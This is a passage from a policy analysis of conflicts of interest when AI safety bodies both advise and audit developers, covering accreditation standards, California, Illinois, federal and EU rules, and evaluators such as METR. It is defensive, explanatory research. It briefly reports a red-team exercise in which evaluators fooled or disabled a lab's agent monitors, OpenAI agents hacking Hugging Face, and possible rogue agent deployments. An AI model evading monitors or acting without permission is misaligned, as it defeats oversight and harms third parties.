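The same conflict arose one level higher, at the non-profit that authorises the assessment firms. This body, now called the Cyber AB, was at first also responsible for training and certifying individual assessors. The Defense Department required it to meet ISO/IEC 17011, the international standard for accreditation bodies. The standard bars an accreditation body from offering the kinds of service it accredits others to provide, which include certifying people. The Cyber AB therefore had to move the training and certification of assessors into a separate organisation.

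The reason for the separation is that the accreditation body would otherwise earn fees from courses for assessors, then judge firms staffed by the people who had passed them. If those firms did poor work, admitting it would mean admitting that the courses were poor. However, the new organisation began as the Cyber AB's subsidiary, so the two still had a financial connection, much like the Joint Commission and its affiliate.

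### Certification bodies: no consultancy for anyone

The strictest rule applies to companies that certify management systems, such as those for controlling quality or pollution. The 2015 edition of the international standard for these certifiers, ISO/IEC 17021-1, bars them from offering management system consultancy, even to organisations they will never certify. The ban also covers every other part of the same legal entity and any organisation the certifier controls. The Joint Commission's arrangement would not meet this standard.

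The standard adds waiting periods for less direct conflicts. If a client got its consultancy from an organisation that has some other relationship with the certifier, the certifier should normally wait at least two years before certifying the system. A certifier that has carried out a client's internal audits should normally wait at least two years before certifying that client. The same minimum usually applies before an individual who advised a client can help to audit it. A certifier may not suggest that certification would be easier, faster or cheaper with a particular consultant.

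A complete ban is simpler to enforce than the CMMC rule because nobody has to check which clients a firm has advised. It also prevents certifiers from exaggerating faults to sell repairs. But it stops experts from dividing their year between the two jobs, which was one of the main advantages of a combined AI body. This matters less in certification, a large international business where companies can still get advice from plenty of independent consultants. In a field with a handful of qualified people, a ban could leave small developers with a strict examiner and nobody to advise them.

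The ban allows clients to choose and pay their certifier, so certifiers still depend on client fees. It also can't ensure that a certificate measures the right thing, as the chemical industry's experience suggests.

### General training and tailored advice

The rules in these sectors mainly restrict help with one client's problems, especially if the examiner will later judge the result. None of the sectors tries to stop examiners from teaching.

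| Sector | What an examiner or its organisation may still do | What the rules restrict | Usual waiting period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals, from June 2027 | Give general education; sell advice early in the cycle | Mock surveys and other paid preparation close to a survey | 12 months |
| Workplace safety | Publish guidance; fund a separate advisory service | Passing consultation findings to inspectors, unless the employer fails to correct a serious hazard | None |
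| Company accounts | Sell most tax advice and other approved services | Eight kinds of service, including bookkeeping and systems design | The period of the audit |
| Defence suppliers | Advise suppliers it won't assess | Assessing a supplier it helped to prepare | 3 years |
| Management systems | Run courses with general content | All management system consultancy | 2 years for related bodies and individuals |

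ISO/IEC 17021-1 has the clearest rule. A certifier's staff may teach a course on management systems if they give only general information and no solutions for a particular client. They can explain what a requirement means or describe good practice in the industry, but they can't write the client's procedures. The CMS definition of consulting grew out of a similar proposal from a commenter. The proposal counted mock surveys, help with a plan to correct faults and specific preparation for a survey as consulting, but not explaining the standards or giving general information about surveys.

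There are two reasons to treat general training more leniently than advice inside one company. An examiner who has taught fifty companies at once has little personal stake in how any one of them applies the lesson. Other people can also attend the course or read the slides, so a rival or a journalist can see whether the examiner gave away answers to the examination.

However, many kinds of help are hard to classify. Commenters asked CMS about template policies, survey-preparation manuals and "gap analysis", which compares a facility with the standards and lists what is missing. CMS declined to rule on individual examples. Its 2024 proposal exempted free education, although free help can still leave an examiner attached to a client.

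For AI developers, a downloadable template for an incident plan would be general advice, but filling it in for a start-up would be tailored advice. Running the examiner's own test on the start-up's model a month before the audit would be like a mock survey. It could spoil the audit even if someone with no part in the audit ran it, because the developer might train the model to refuse those questions without making it any safer. A shared body could offer practice tests to everyone if it kept a separate set of questions for the audit.

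Separating advice from examination is hardest on the smallest developers. A large company can send two engineers on a general course and let them work out how the lessons apply. A ten-person company may need someone to look at its model and say which safeguard to fix first, which its examiner usually can't do. The workplace safety programme solves this by paying a separate adviser. A combined AI body without such funding would have to use different people for advice and examination or limit itself to confidential reviews.

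Waiting periods would also need to change. Three years is a normal interval between assessments of a hospital or a defence supplier, but a developer may release several models in one year. A 12-month wait could block an examiner from judging a new model that its colleagues never worked on. It could also expire while safeguards designed by those colleagues were still in use. A better rule would bar anyone who helped to design a safeguard from examining any model that still relied on it.

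## What AI audit laws and standards say about auditors who also advise

California now bars AI auditors from judging safeguards they designed, however long ago. Most other American laws and bills on AI audits focus on who owns and pays the auditor, and leave advice largely unregulated. They also apply only to the biggest developers, so few members of a shared body would have to follow them.

An invented case helps to compare the rules. A federation has 200 members, each with one vote for its board. In March it writes a safety plan for a member company that has 30 employees and makes a companion chatbot. The plan sets out how the company will test the chatbot, filter dangerous replies and respond to incidents. In October the federation audits the company to see whether it follows the plan and whether the plan is good enough.

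### California's ban on self-review

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 regulates "covered AI audits", which examine the controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. From 2029, only auditors registered with the state may sell or carry out these audits. SB 813 offers auditors an optional credential as an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that the state recognises as able to assess AI risks.

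The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) forbids a registered auditor to evaluate anything that it "materially designed, developed, implemented, or operated" for the company. The auditor can be a person or a corporation, so a federation that had done such work for a developer couldn't avoid the ban by sending a different employee to do the audit or by setting up an internal firewall. Moving the advisers to a separate organisation might not be enough either, because auditors must also avoid any relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. The law has no specific rule on sister companies.

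The word "operated" could be a particular problem for a shared body. If the federation ran one content filter for all its members, it couldn't audit how well that filter met state requirements. A template that any member can download is probably safer, because the federation didn't design it for one company.

The ban covers only controls that state law requires. California regulates companion chatbots, so the March plan probably contains some of these controls, which the federation couldn't audit. If the member instead made software that summarises chemistry papers, state law might require nothing in the plan. The October audit would then fall outside AB 1405, and the federation could do it without registering.

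AB 1405 also has a 12-month rule, but it applies to people who move from the developer to the auditor. An engineer who was responsible for the chatbot's safety can't help audit that work until a year after leaving the company. The rule doesn't affect the federation's advisers, who never worked for the member, though it could apply to a safety officer whom several members employed jointly. An earlier version would also have stopped auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting a job there only while they are taking part in the audit.

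Auditors may still give some advice, and where appropriate their reports must describe measures that would fix each fault. This creates a smaller self-review problem a year later, when the auditor judges whether its own suggestion worked. The ban would probably apply or not depending on how detailed the suggestion was. Telling the company to test its filter in Spanish is hardly design work, but writing the Spanish tests might be.

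Licensed accounting firms can satisfy the law by following their own profession's independence rules. Those rules rely partly on weighing threats to independence against safeguards, so an accounting firm may find it easier than a federation to argue that it can advise and audit the same developer.

The definition of a covered AI audit doesn't depend on who will read the report. A confidential review that checks compliance with state law may therefore need a registered auditor, and the ban on self-review may also apply. This would be a drawback for a combined body, because the conflict between its two roles does the least harm in confidential reviews.

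The rules for IVOs are still unwritten. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must consider whether an IVO depends on the assessed company for its operations or management, and whether the company can control its conclusions. The company may pay the IVO at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. A member with one vote in 200 doesn't control the federation, but a federation of five developers, or one that borrowed its examiners from its members, would have more trouble showing its independence.

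SB 813 doesn't expressly ban auditors from consultancy, though the agency could add a ban. The agency must hold working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies, and it can ask start-ups for their views, so smaller developers will have some chance to argue for rules that suit a shared body.

### What California may do next

On 18 September Newsom ordered officials to publish the IVO criteria by 1 May 2027, eight months early, and to complete key work on the register of auditors by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

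The order also asked experts whether each frontier lab should have an IVO on site. An auditor working beside a company's engineers would notice problems early, but the engineers would also start asking for advice. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reports that the proposals included having third parties write the labs' safety plans, although its list of the order's requests mentions only checking the plans. If one IVO both wrote and checked a lab's plan, the state would be requiring the kind of self-review that AB 1405 forbids.

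The four experts published their recommendations on 18 November. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that they want the state to license auditors and to revoke the licences of those that lose their independence or expertise. They also suggest that the state consider assigning auditors, so that AI companies no longer hire their own. Rif Saurous of the non-profit evaluator METR had told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs. Assignment by the state should reduce that pressure. The Gujarat trial supports this, though it tested assignment only alongside other changes.

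Another recommendation would add a surcharge to the fees AI companies pay their auditors and spend the money on CalCompute, a public cloud-computing scheme meant to widen access to AI. Surcharges on large companies' audits would then help fund computing power that smaller developers could use, without making one body responsible for both the audits and the computing power.

The recommendations could also extend audits to smaller developers. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes baseline standards for all AI companies and mandatory independent testing during training, development and deployment. But Newsom's order was mainly about frontier developers, and legislators would have to turn the proposals into bills and decide which developers to cover.

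### Illinois: yearly audits and shared financial interests

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, and the yearly audits begin in 2028. California and New York already make large developers describe how they use outside assessors, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that neither state's frontier law requires an audit.

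The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) applies its audit requirement to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay for the audit but can't make the payment depend on the result. The report must disclose any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on it.

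The text doesn't define "financial interest". Auditors normally use the term for shares, loans and similar investments, so a consultancy fee probably doesn't count. An independent firm could therefore write a large developer's safety framework in March and audit the developer in October, as long as it disclosed the conflict. However, the audit must follow generally accepted auditing standards, which might rule out self-review. If they don't, the law relies mainly on disclosure, which had mixed results in experiments.

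A federation could fail this test even if it gave no advice. If members own shares in it, as cooperative banks often do in their central institutions, each member has a financial interest in its own auditor. A non-profit association that charges membership fees but issues no shares might pass.

Illinois has no licence or register for auditors. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that John Curran, the Republican leader in the state Senate, complained in May that nothing seemed to stop his next-door neighbour from being the auditor. Legislators then amended the bill to clarify who could be an auditor. An auditor now needs "demonstrated competence", which includes experience of employing or hiring experts in frontier safety.

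James and Chase Malackowski, who run an AI assurance company, argued in The Korea Times that the law requires a profession that doesn't yet exist. They say accounting firms have not yet built frontier expertise into their audit methods, and many specialist evaluators have research relationships with developers that the law forbids. They probably read the law too strictly, because two organisations can do research together without owning or lending anything. They also stand to gain from demand for new auditors. But if qualified auditors are as scarce as they suggest, a strict ban on consultancy could leave some developers without an auditor.

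A smaller company could still have duties other than an audit. The law treats anyone who modifies another company's model as a frontier developer if the modified version meets the computing threshold, which includes the original training as well as any later fine-tuning. A start-up that adapts a very large open model might therefore have to publish basic information about its version and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the original developer's computing counts toward the start-up's total.

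### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would set national rules for developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would group these developers by their total revenue and spending over three years.

| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Outside examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Any | None |
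| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Yearly audit of whether the developer follows its safety framework |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The yearly audit, plus an assessment by a licensed IVO at least every six months |

A developer must pass both financial thresholds to move up a tier, so a lab that had spent $5 billion but sold almost nothing would need no audit. Officials could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor, said the bill focuses on a handful of companies, not start-ups, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte.

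The conflict rules for the yearly audit are almost the same as those in Illinois. The rules for IVOs are stricter. To get a licence, an organisation would have to show that it was independent of the whole AI industry, which a federation with a board elected by AI developers could hardly do. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write detailed rules on conflicts of interest and funding, and could decide then whether to restrict consultancy.

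The bill would nevertheless require IVOs to give advice. An IVO would recommend corrective actions, read the developer's account of how it would carry them out, and give an opinion within seven days on whether they were adequate, so it would be judging the results of its own recommendations. The Commerce Department could order another assessment to reproduce the findings, much like a back-check.

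An IVO could also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have unacceptable risks. It would keep the licence if it could show that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer didn't make. This gives it a strong reason to report what it finds, even about a developer that pays it well. But the bill would protect IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, which removes another reason to be careful.

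The bill's prospects are uncertain. The House referred it to two committees on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that its lead sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined package might reach a vote in December. Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections. On 1 December, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) called the direction of AI policy in the new Congress unclear in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. If the bill doesn't pass before the present Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

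If the bill did pass, it would override state laws that impose audits on frontier developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the Illinois law as one of its targets. The effect on AB 1405 is harder to predict because that law places duties on auditors, while the bill would block new state duties on developers.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has the strictest rule on consultancy. Some high-risk AI systems need approval from a *notified body*, a certifier that a member state has authorised. Under Article 31, a notified body can't be directly involved in designing or developing high-risk AI systems. It must also avoid any activity that might conflict with its independent judgement, particularly consultancy.

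Article 31 also requires a notified body to be independent of the developer's competitors. A federation of AI developers could fail this requirement even if it never advised anyone, because two members that sold similar products would each have a vote in the organisation that certified the other.

However, most smaller developers in the EU don't need a notified body. A company that makes CV-sorting software, for example, normally assesses its own system and signs a declaration that it meets the rules. A federation can help write the assessment and later check it, because the company remains responsible for the result. Outside certification is needed mainly for some biometric systems and for products such as medical devices that already need it under other EU laws.

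The European Commission's AI Office both helps developers and enforces the AI Act. It provides guidance and templates, but it can also demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate those models. The Commission can fine the developers. The office doesn't depend on their fees, so it has less reason than a private auditor to keep them happy. But a developer may hesitate to ask the office for help with a dangerous flaw, because the office could then investigate the developer.

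### Proposals for independent auditors

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose rules that go well beyond those in Illinois. They want auditors to be free from commercial and political influence and to disclose their financial relationships. They also propose standard contract terms to stop developers from shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people moving between industry and auditing. Finally, they call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

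A federation that had just written a member's safety plan would have trouble meeting that standard, even if it disclosed the work. But Brundage and colleagues recognise that one organisation may not have all the necessary experts, and would let auditors hire subcontractors or form consortia. An independent auditor could then lead the October audit and bring in the federation's specialist in self-harm for questions unrelated to her own advice. The lead auditor would still have to watch for favouritism.

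They also recommend a body to oversee the auditors, similar to the accounting board that Congress created after Enron. Their proposals are for frontier developers, which they define as those whose systems are no more than a year behind the best. Some fairly small developers would meet that definition, including some that fall below every financial threshold in the American laws.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), deals with the shortage of auditors differently. It argues that there is no healthy market for IVOs yet, so government examiners should do all the work at first. Once there were enough good IVOs, each developer would choose one for every category of risk and the government would assign another. If the chosen IVO kept finding fewer problems than the assigned one, officials would have reason to suspect it of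 leniency. The government would still carry out some examinations itself to keep the skill to check the others. The plan covers only developers that have trained or begun training a model at the 10²⁶ level and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

Evaluators have also produced a voluntary standard, AEF-1, through the AI Evaluator Forum. It sets minimum conditions for access, transparency and independence in outside evaluations. The standard could influence California's rules, because the state agency must consider existing standards, including those from AI auditors, when it writes the IVO criteria.

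### The October audit under each set of rules

The chatbot company is too small for the audit duties in Illinois and the FRONTIER Act to apply. The table shows how their conflict rules would apply to the federation if the company were large enough, and how the EU rule would apply to the federation if the company's product needed assessment by a notified body.

| Rules | Does the 30-person company need an outside audit? | Could the federation audit in October? |
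|---|---|---|
| California, AB 1405 | No | Barred for controls that state law requires; otherwise the law doesn't apply |
| California, IVO credential | No | Unclear until the state publishes its criteria; AB 1405 still applies to covered audits |
| Illinois | No | Probably allowed with disclosure, unless members have a financial interest in the federation |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | No | As in Illinois |
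| FRONTIER Act, licensed IVO | No | Unclear on consultancy, but the federation would probably not get a licence |
| EU, notified body | Only for certain kinds of product | Barred |
| Brundage and colleagues' proposal | Not a law | Disclosure required, but hard to reconcile with their standard of independence |

Waiting longer wouldn't help in California, where the ban lasts as long as the auditor would be evaluating its own work. The federation could instead publish a general template in March and let the company write its own plan, though a team of 30 might write a worse plan.

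California would also let the federation advise some members and audit others, because the self-review ban concerns work done for the company under audit. The federation would still have to show that its ties to the audited members didn't impair its independence. A notified body in the EU has much less freedom, because the restriction on consultancy extends beyond its own clients.

### Voluntary audits for smaller developers

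Revenue and spending thresholds exempt nearly all smaller developers in the United States from mandatory audits. A company with $400 million in annual revenue is below the Illinois threshold, whatever it trains. A start-up that adapts an open model for law firms would probably never reach the FRONTIER Act's spending threshold. The computing threshold may also miss capable models because, as ARI points out, better algorithms let developers match today's frontier models with less computing power.

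The clearest legal benefit of a voluntary audit is in California. If someone sues the chatbot company over harm from its product, SB 813 makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, as long as the auditor followed a standard identified under the law. A legal overview on Mondaq suggests that courts may treat such an audit as a mitigating factor. But an audit could also help the victim. If the October report warned that the chatbot sometimes encouraged self-harm and the company released it unchanged, the victim's lawyers would want to use the report as evidence. A company with a weak product may therefore prefer not to be audited.

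An audit by the federation would probably carry less weight in court, because the other side's lawyers could point out that the federation had written the plan it was praising. The audit would also be illegal if it covered controls that state law requires. The company would have to pay a second firm to get the full benefit of an audit.

Some of that expense may be avoidable. SB 813 directs the agency to accept reports prepared for similar requirements where practicable, as long as they satisfy its own. A company already audited under a standard such as ISO 42001, which covers AI management, might have to address only the requirements that audit didn't cover. Mondaq also advises investors to ask whether a company has had an audit and fixed the faults it found.

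Customers could eventually make audits necessary for smaller developers without any new law. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits when they buy frontier AI, especially in health and defence. If public hospitals similarly required audits from every supplier, a ten-person company with a medical chatbot would need one to sell to them. The hospitals would then have to decide whether to accept an audit from the federation that had trained the company's staff.

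## How AI evaluators already mix help with examination

METR, a non-profit that tests the most advanced AI models, has also advised many of their developers on safety policies. It takes no money from AI companies, but it can't examine their systems unless they give it access. It works mostly with the largest labs. Smaller developers can turn to free tools and templates, or to commercial firms that sometimes help a client define a good result before testing for it.

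### METR as adviser and evaluator

In 2023 METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy, in which a developer commits to stronger safeguards as its models become more dangerous. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have since published one. Most are very large, but the list includes Cohere and Magic, a start-up that builds coding models.

METR reported in its *Response to Request for Information* (2025), a submission to the US government, that it had advised many of the leading developers on these policies, though it didn't name them. It had also evaluated models such as OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in partnership with their developers, usually before release.

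Helping developers and examining them conflict less than they might seem to. When METR measures how long a software task a model can complete, it isn't judging its own policy advice. A conflict is more likely when METR reviews a company's account of its own risks, as it did in October and November 2026 for two sections of an Anthropic report, according to METR's *Updates*. An evaluator that had helped a company choose its danger thresholds might be slow to notice that they were set at the wrong level.

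Some of METR's examinations also help the company being examined. One of its researchers spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat the software that watches the company's AI agents for serious misbehaviour. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, although the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. This gave Anthropic a list of weaknesses to repair. If METR later tests the repairs, it will be reviewing its own work only to a small extent, as long as Anthropic's own engineers designed them.

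METR published that result even though it was unflattering. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, also concluded that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. This is some evidence that METR's advisory work hasn't made it lenient, but only a second examiner with the same access could show whether METR left anything out.

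Outsiders also need to know whom METR has advised. METR promises that its reports on companies will disclose any conflict of interest it can't remove. But METR (2026) describes a confidentiality policy that covers its relationships with labs, its policy work and its funding. METR assigns information to one of six levels, from public to internally siloed, so some of its advice may stay secret.

METR was more open about gpt-oss, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. In October 2025 it published the changes it had recommended to OpenAI's safety experiments and what OpenAI did in response. A shared body could also publish its tailored advice, without any trade secrets, so that outsiders could see where its examiners were judging their colleagues' ideas.

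### Money and access

METR relies on donations. AI companies give it free use of their models, which would otherwise be expensive. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, has acknowledged that this creates conflicting incentives. She also mentioned donations from lab employees, but METR now refuses any from the staff of frontier companies.

Other donors now give large sums. METR secured about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. A federation of 200 developers that each paid $25,000 a year would need about 14 years to raise as much. In October, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving gave $22.7 million to the research group Epoch AI, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. Donations can bias an evaluator too, since people who worry about AI may prefer to fund evaluators that report alarming results.

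Apollo Research, an evaluator known for its tests of deceptive behaviour in AI models, generally asks for a fair market price for its work, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It rejects payment that depends on the result, as well as separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in an organisation can't help evaluate it. Fees make Apollo depend on its clients more directly than METR does, but they could fund far more evaluations of small developers than donors would, if those developers could afford the fees.

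An evaluator that refuses fees may still not control what it examines. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR (2026) sent two employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, to OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, and took no payment. But the agreement with OpenAI covered only how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together in the attack. According to Redwood Research, it excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and OpenAI's plans to fix the problem.

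OpenAI had other forms of control over an earlier evaluation, in which METR tested its model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account, as METR (2026) disclosed at the top of it.

Access can therefore influence an evaluator much as a fee does. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California Assembly, said evaluators had told her they had to be careful "because we want them to let us back in", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, suggests that companies and governments pool money to pay evaluators, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea. A pool would keep an evaluator's income from depending on the developer it examines, but it would not help much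 with access, which is METR's main problem.

In September, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking the most advanced AI companies to admit several evaluation groups, give them the same access as the companies' own safety staff and leave them full editorial control. If three groups examined the same model, a company would gain less by shutting out the harshest one. A small developer could hardly host three groups, though it might give several of them a copy of its model.

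SaferAI, a French non-profit, avoids the problem by rating public documents. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), all of SaferAI, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria for how the companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risks. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported on an earlier round of ratings, which found weak practices even at companies that emphasise safety. It is unclear whether SaferAI has also advised any of the companies it scored.

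SaferAI scores companies on their frameworks, so a company can't prevent a harsh score by withholding access. But a framework shows what a company has promised, not what it does. The method also works poorly for smaller developers, because many have never written a framework.

### The OpenAI firings

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI suspected the three of leaking secrets about its model designs to an outside safety researcher, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times. Balesni said OpenAI's investigators had identified the outside researcher as Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood contractor on METR's team. Greenblatt denies leaking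 confidential information to the press, and has since joined METR.

The two sides disagree about most of what happened.

| Issue | The researchers' account | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the firings | OpenAI punished them for speaking out on safety or working with outside groups | They broke clear rules on sensitive information, more than once |
| Contact with evaluators | Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI cited it when firing them; both deny sharing secrets | The misconduct went beyond work with one outside group |
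| Disappearing messages on the app Signal | A basic security practice in Silicon Valley | Staff had no approval to use Signal, but this wasn't the only reason |
| An executive's email | Wang says OpenAI failed to remove her old access, and that she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it | The access itself wasn't the problem |
| Future work with evaluators | OpenAI may use the firings as an excuse to withdraw | OpenAI remains committed to it |

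The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes a post in which Korbak wrote that talking to METR had been his job. METR declined to comment on the firings, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI did not publicly detail the information it accused the three researchers of mishandling, so outsiders had no good way to judge who was right.

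OpenAI kept giving METR access. On 22 October, METR published the results of a three-week attack by one of its own employees and one from Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring system. They found several new weaknesses, though METR said OpenAI had redacted some of what METR could share. The same month, Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" to its systems, but told its own employees not to discuss certain subjects with them, including the design of its models.

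The dispute exposes a gap in Adams and Ferreira's model, which treats a company as one person deciding whether to confide in an examiner. In practice, executives sign the agreement, but employees decide what to mention. An employee who could be fired for saying too much has a strong reason to say little, even if the company would benefit from openness. Korbak said former colleagues had become afraid to talk to outside groups. The commentator Zvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, argued that OpenAI could reassure them only by giving something up or sending some other credible signal, since any company would claim to welcome openness.

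Staff at a small developer might be even more cautious, because the founder of a ten-person company could probably guess who had told the examiner about a flaw. The fired researchers asked OpenAI for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety groups. A shared body could put such rules in its membership contract, including a list of subjects staff may always discuss and a ban on retaliation.

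### The Frontier Model Forum and public institutes

The Frontier Model Forum helps its members with safety but does not certify them. In 2025 the members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In a report on third-party assessments, the Frontier Model Forum describes three jobs that outsiders can do for a developer:

- *confirmation*, which checks the developer's own tests, for instance by repeating them;
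- *robustness*, which examines the developer's safety claims with different methods;
- *supplementation*, which adds expertise or staff that the developer lacks.

Supplementation is effectively a form of support. A biologist who designed a test for a developer and later confirmed the results would be reviewing her own work. The report calls for assessors who repeat tests to be independent of the development process, but it sets no waiting period between supplementation and confirmation.

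The report is public, but it describes practices at companies with their own assessment teams. A ten-person company may have no internal tests to confirm, so it mainly needs supplementation. The Forum acknowledges that few organisations can do rigorous assessments, and that people who understand both AI and a field such as biosecurity are rare. It calls for training, accreditation and sustainable funding for assessors. More assessors would eventually help small developers too, but for now these developers have to compete with some of the world's richest companies for the same experts.

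METR offers smaller developers slightly more direct help. Its *Published company policies* page includes an example safety framework for "pre-frontier" AI, which METR describes as illustrative, not as a recommendation. On the same page, METR invites only frontier labs to ask for help with their policies.

Public institutes give more away. The UK AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, a free testing tool, and also tests leading models itself. Singapore offers a similar free tool, Moonshot, and a "starter kit" for testing applications built on language models. The kit may suit small developers better than most guidance, since many of them build such applications rather than train models from scratch. It is unclear how many small developers use any of these tools.

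In 2026 the UK and Singapore institutes and eight other members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed joint guidance on testing, *Best Practice*. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network wrote it for third-party evaluators. *Best Practice* covers automated tests that others have built. It leaves out red-teaming, most questions about AI agents and the interpretation of results, so a small developer could follow it carefully and still not know whether a score of 80% was good enough.

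The guidance also warns that a model may score higher if its training data included the test questions, and suggests keeping questions or answers private. An institute that gives away its software therefore still needs some unpublished questions for its own examinations.

### Commercial evaluators

Other evaluators serve ordinary businesses, such as insurers and car makers, and mix help with examination more thoroughly. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, by the AI governance non-profit Fathom, includes interviews with several of them. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, described a car industry client that feared its AI system would distract drivers. No standard test existed, so her company created one. Chowdhury says she works with clients to define a good result "a hundred percent of the time".

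The client therefore helps to write its own test. This may be unavoidable when there is no accepted standard, and the client often knows best how people will use its product. But an evaluator who has spent weeks agreeing on a definition of "safe" with a client may find it awkward to decide later that the definition was too weak. A shared body could reduce this problem by writing one test for all members with similar products. This would also save each member the cost of developing a test from scratch.

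Some firms build platforms that clients use to run their own tests, and Fathom reports that many providers combine several kinds of work. A start-up could therefore buy testing software from the same firm that later evaluates its product, and that firm would have little reason to question results from its own software. Fathom does not say how often this happens, but it notes that many evaluators have commercial ties to companies they might evaluate, and that the field has no shared rules on independence.

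Buyers can't easily tell good evaluators from bad ones. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that outsiders have no way to know whether a company is equipped for the work, and that he would start by building an accreditation system. Voluntary standards such as AEF-1, which METR's *Careers* lists among the organization's contributions, only partly solve this problem.

### A market of private verifiers

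Fathom wants governments to turn this loose collection of firms into a licensed market. Under its proposal, a government would set safety outcomes and license IVOs to check whether developers met them. Developers could choose to join, and those that passed would get some protection from lawsuits. An IVO whose clients failed to meet the government's standards could lose its licence. California's new credential for IVOs follows part of this plan.

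The plan's main attraction is that officials would not have to know how to test an AI system. IVOs would compete to find better methods, and the government would judge the results. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, also argues that the plan would separate technical findings from political decisions about what to do with them. Competition might also lower prices for small developers.

Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, replies that IVOs would compete to be quick, cheap and lenient. He compares them to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid these agencies to rate bundles of loans, and a bank that disliked one agency's rating could go to another. The government had certified the agencies, but the penalties for bad ratings came years later and never threatened their survival. An agency that had refused to give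 lenient ratings would have lost business immediately.

Customers might not correct this. Someone who buys a building wants it to be fireproof, but Scholl expects some buyers of AI to see a lenient IVO as an advantage, because strict safeguards can make a product less useful and much of the harm would fall on other people.

His comparison fits some dangers better than others. If a chatbot leaks customers' data, somebody may notice within weeks and ask who verified the chatbot. A model that could help a terrorist might cause no harm for years, and meanwhile a lenient IVO would keep winning clients. Small developers would also have less power over an IVO than a big bank had over a rating agency, since each would provide only a little of the IVO's income, but they could still all gradually move to the most lenient one.

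Random assignment would stop developers from shopping around. Scholl objects that it would also destroy the competition meant to improve the tests. The Gujarat trial suggests a partial answer, because it assigned auditors at random and still paid the accurate ones more. A government could similarly give more work to IVOs whose findings held up in repeat tests. IVOs would then compete to satisfy whoever ran the repeat tests rather than developers, at least where results were measurable.

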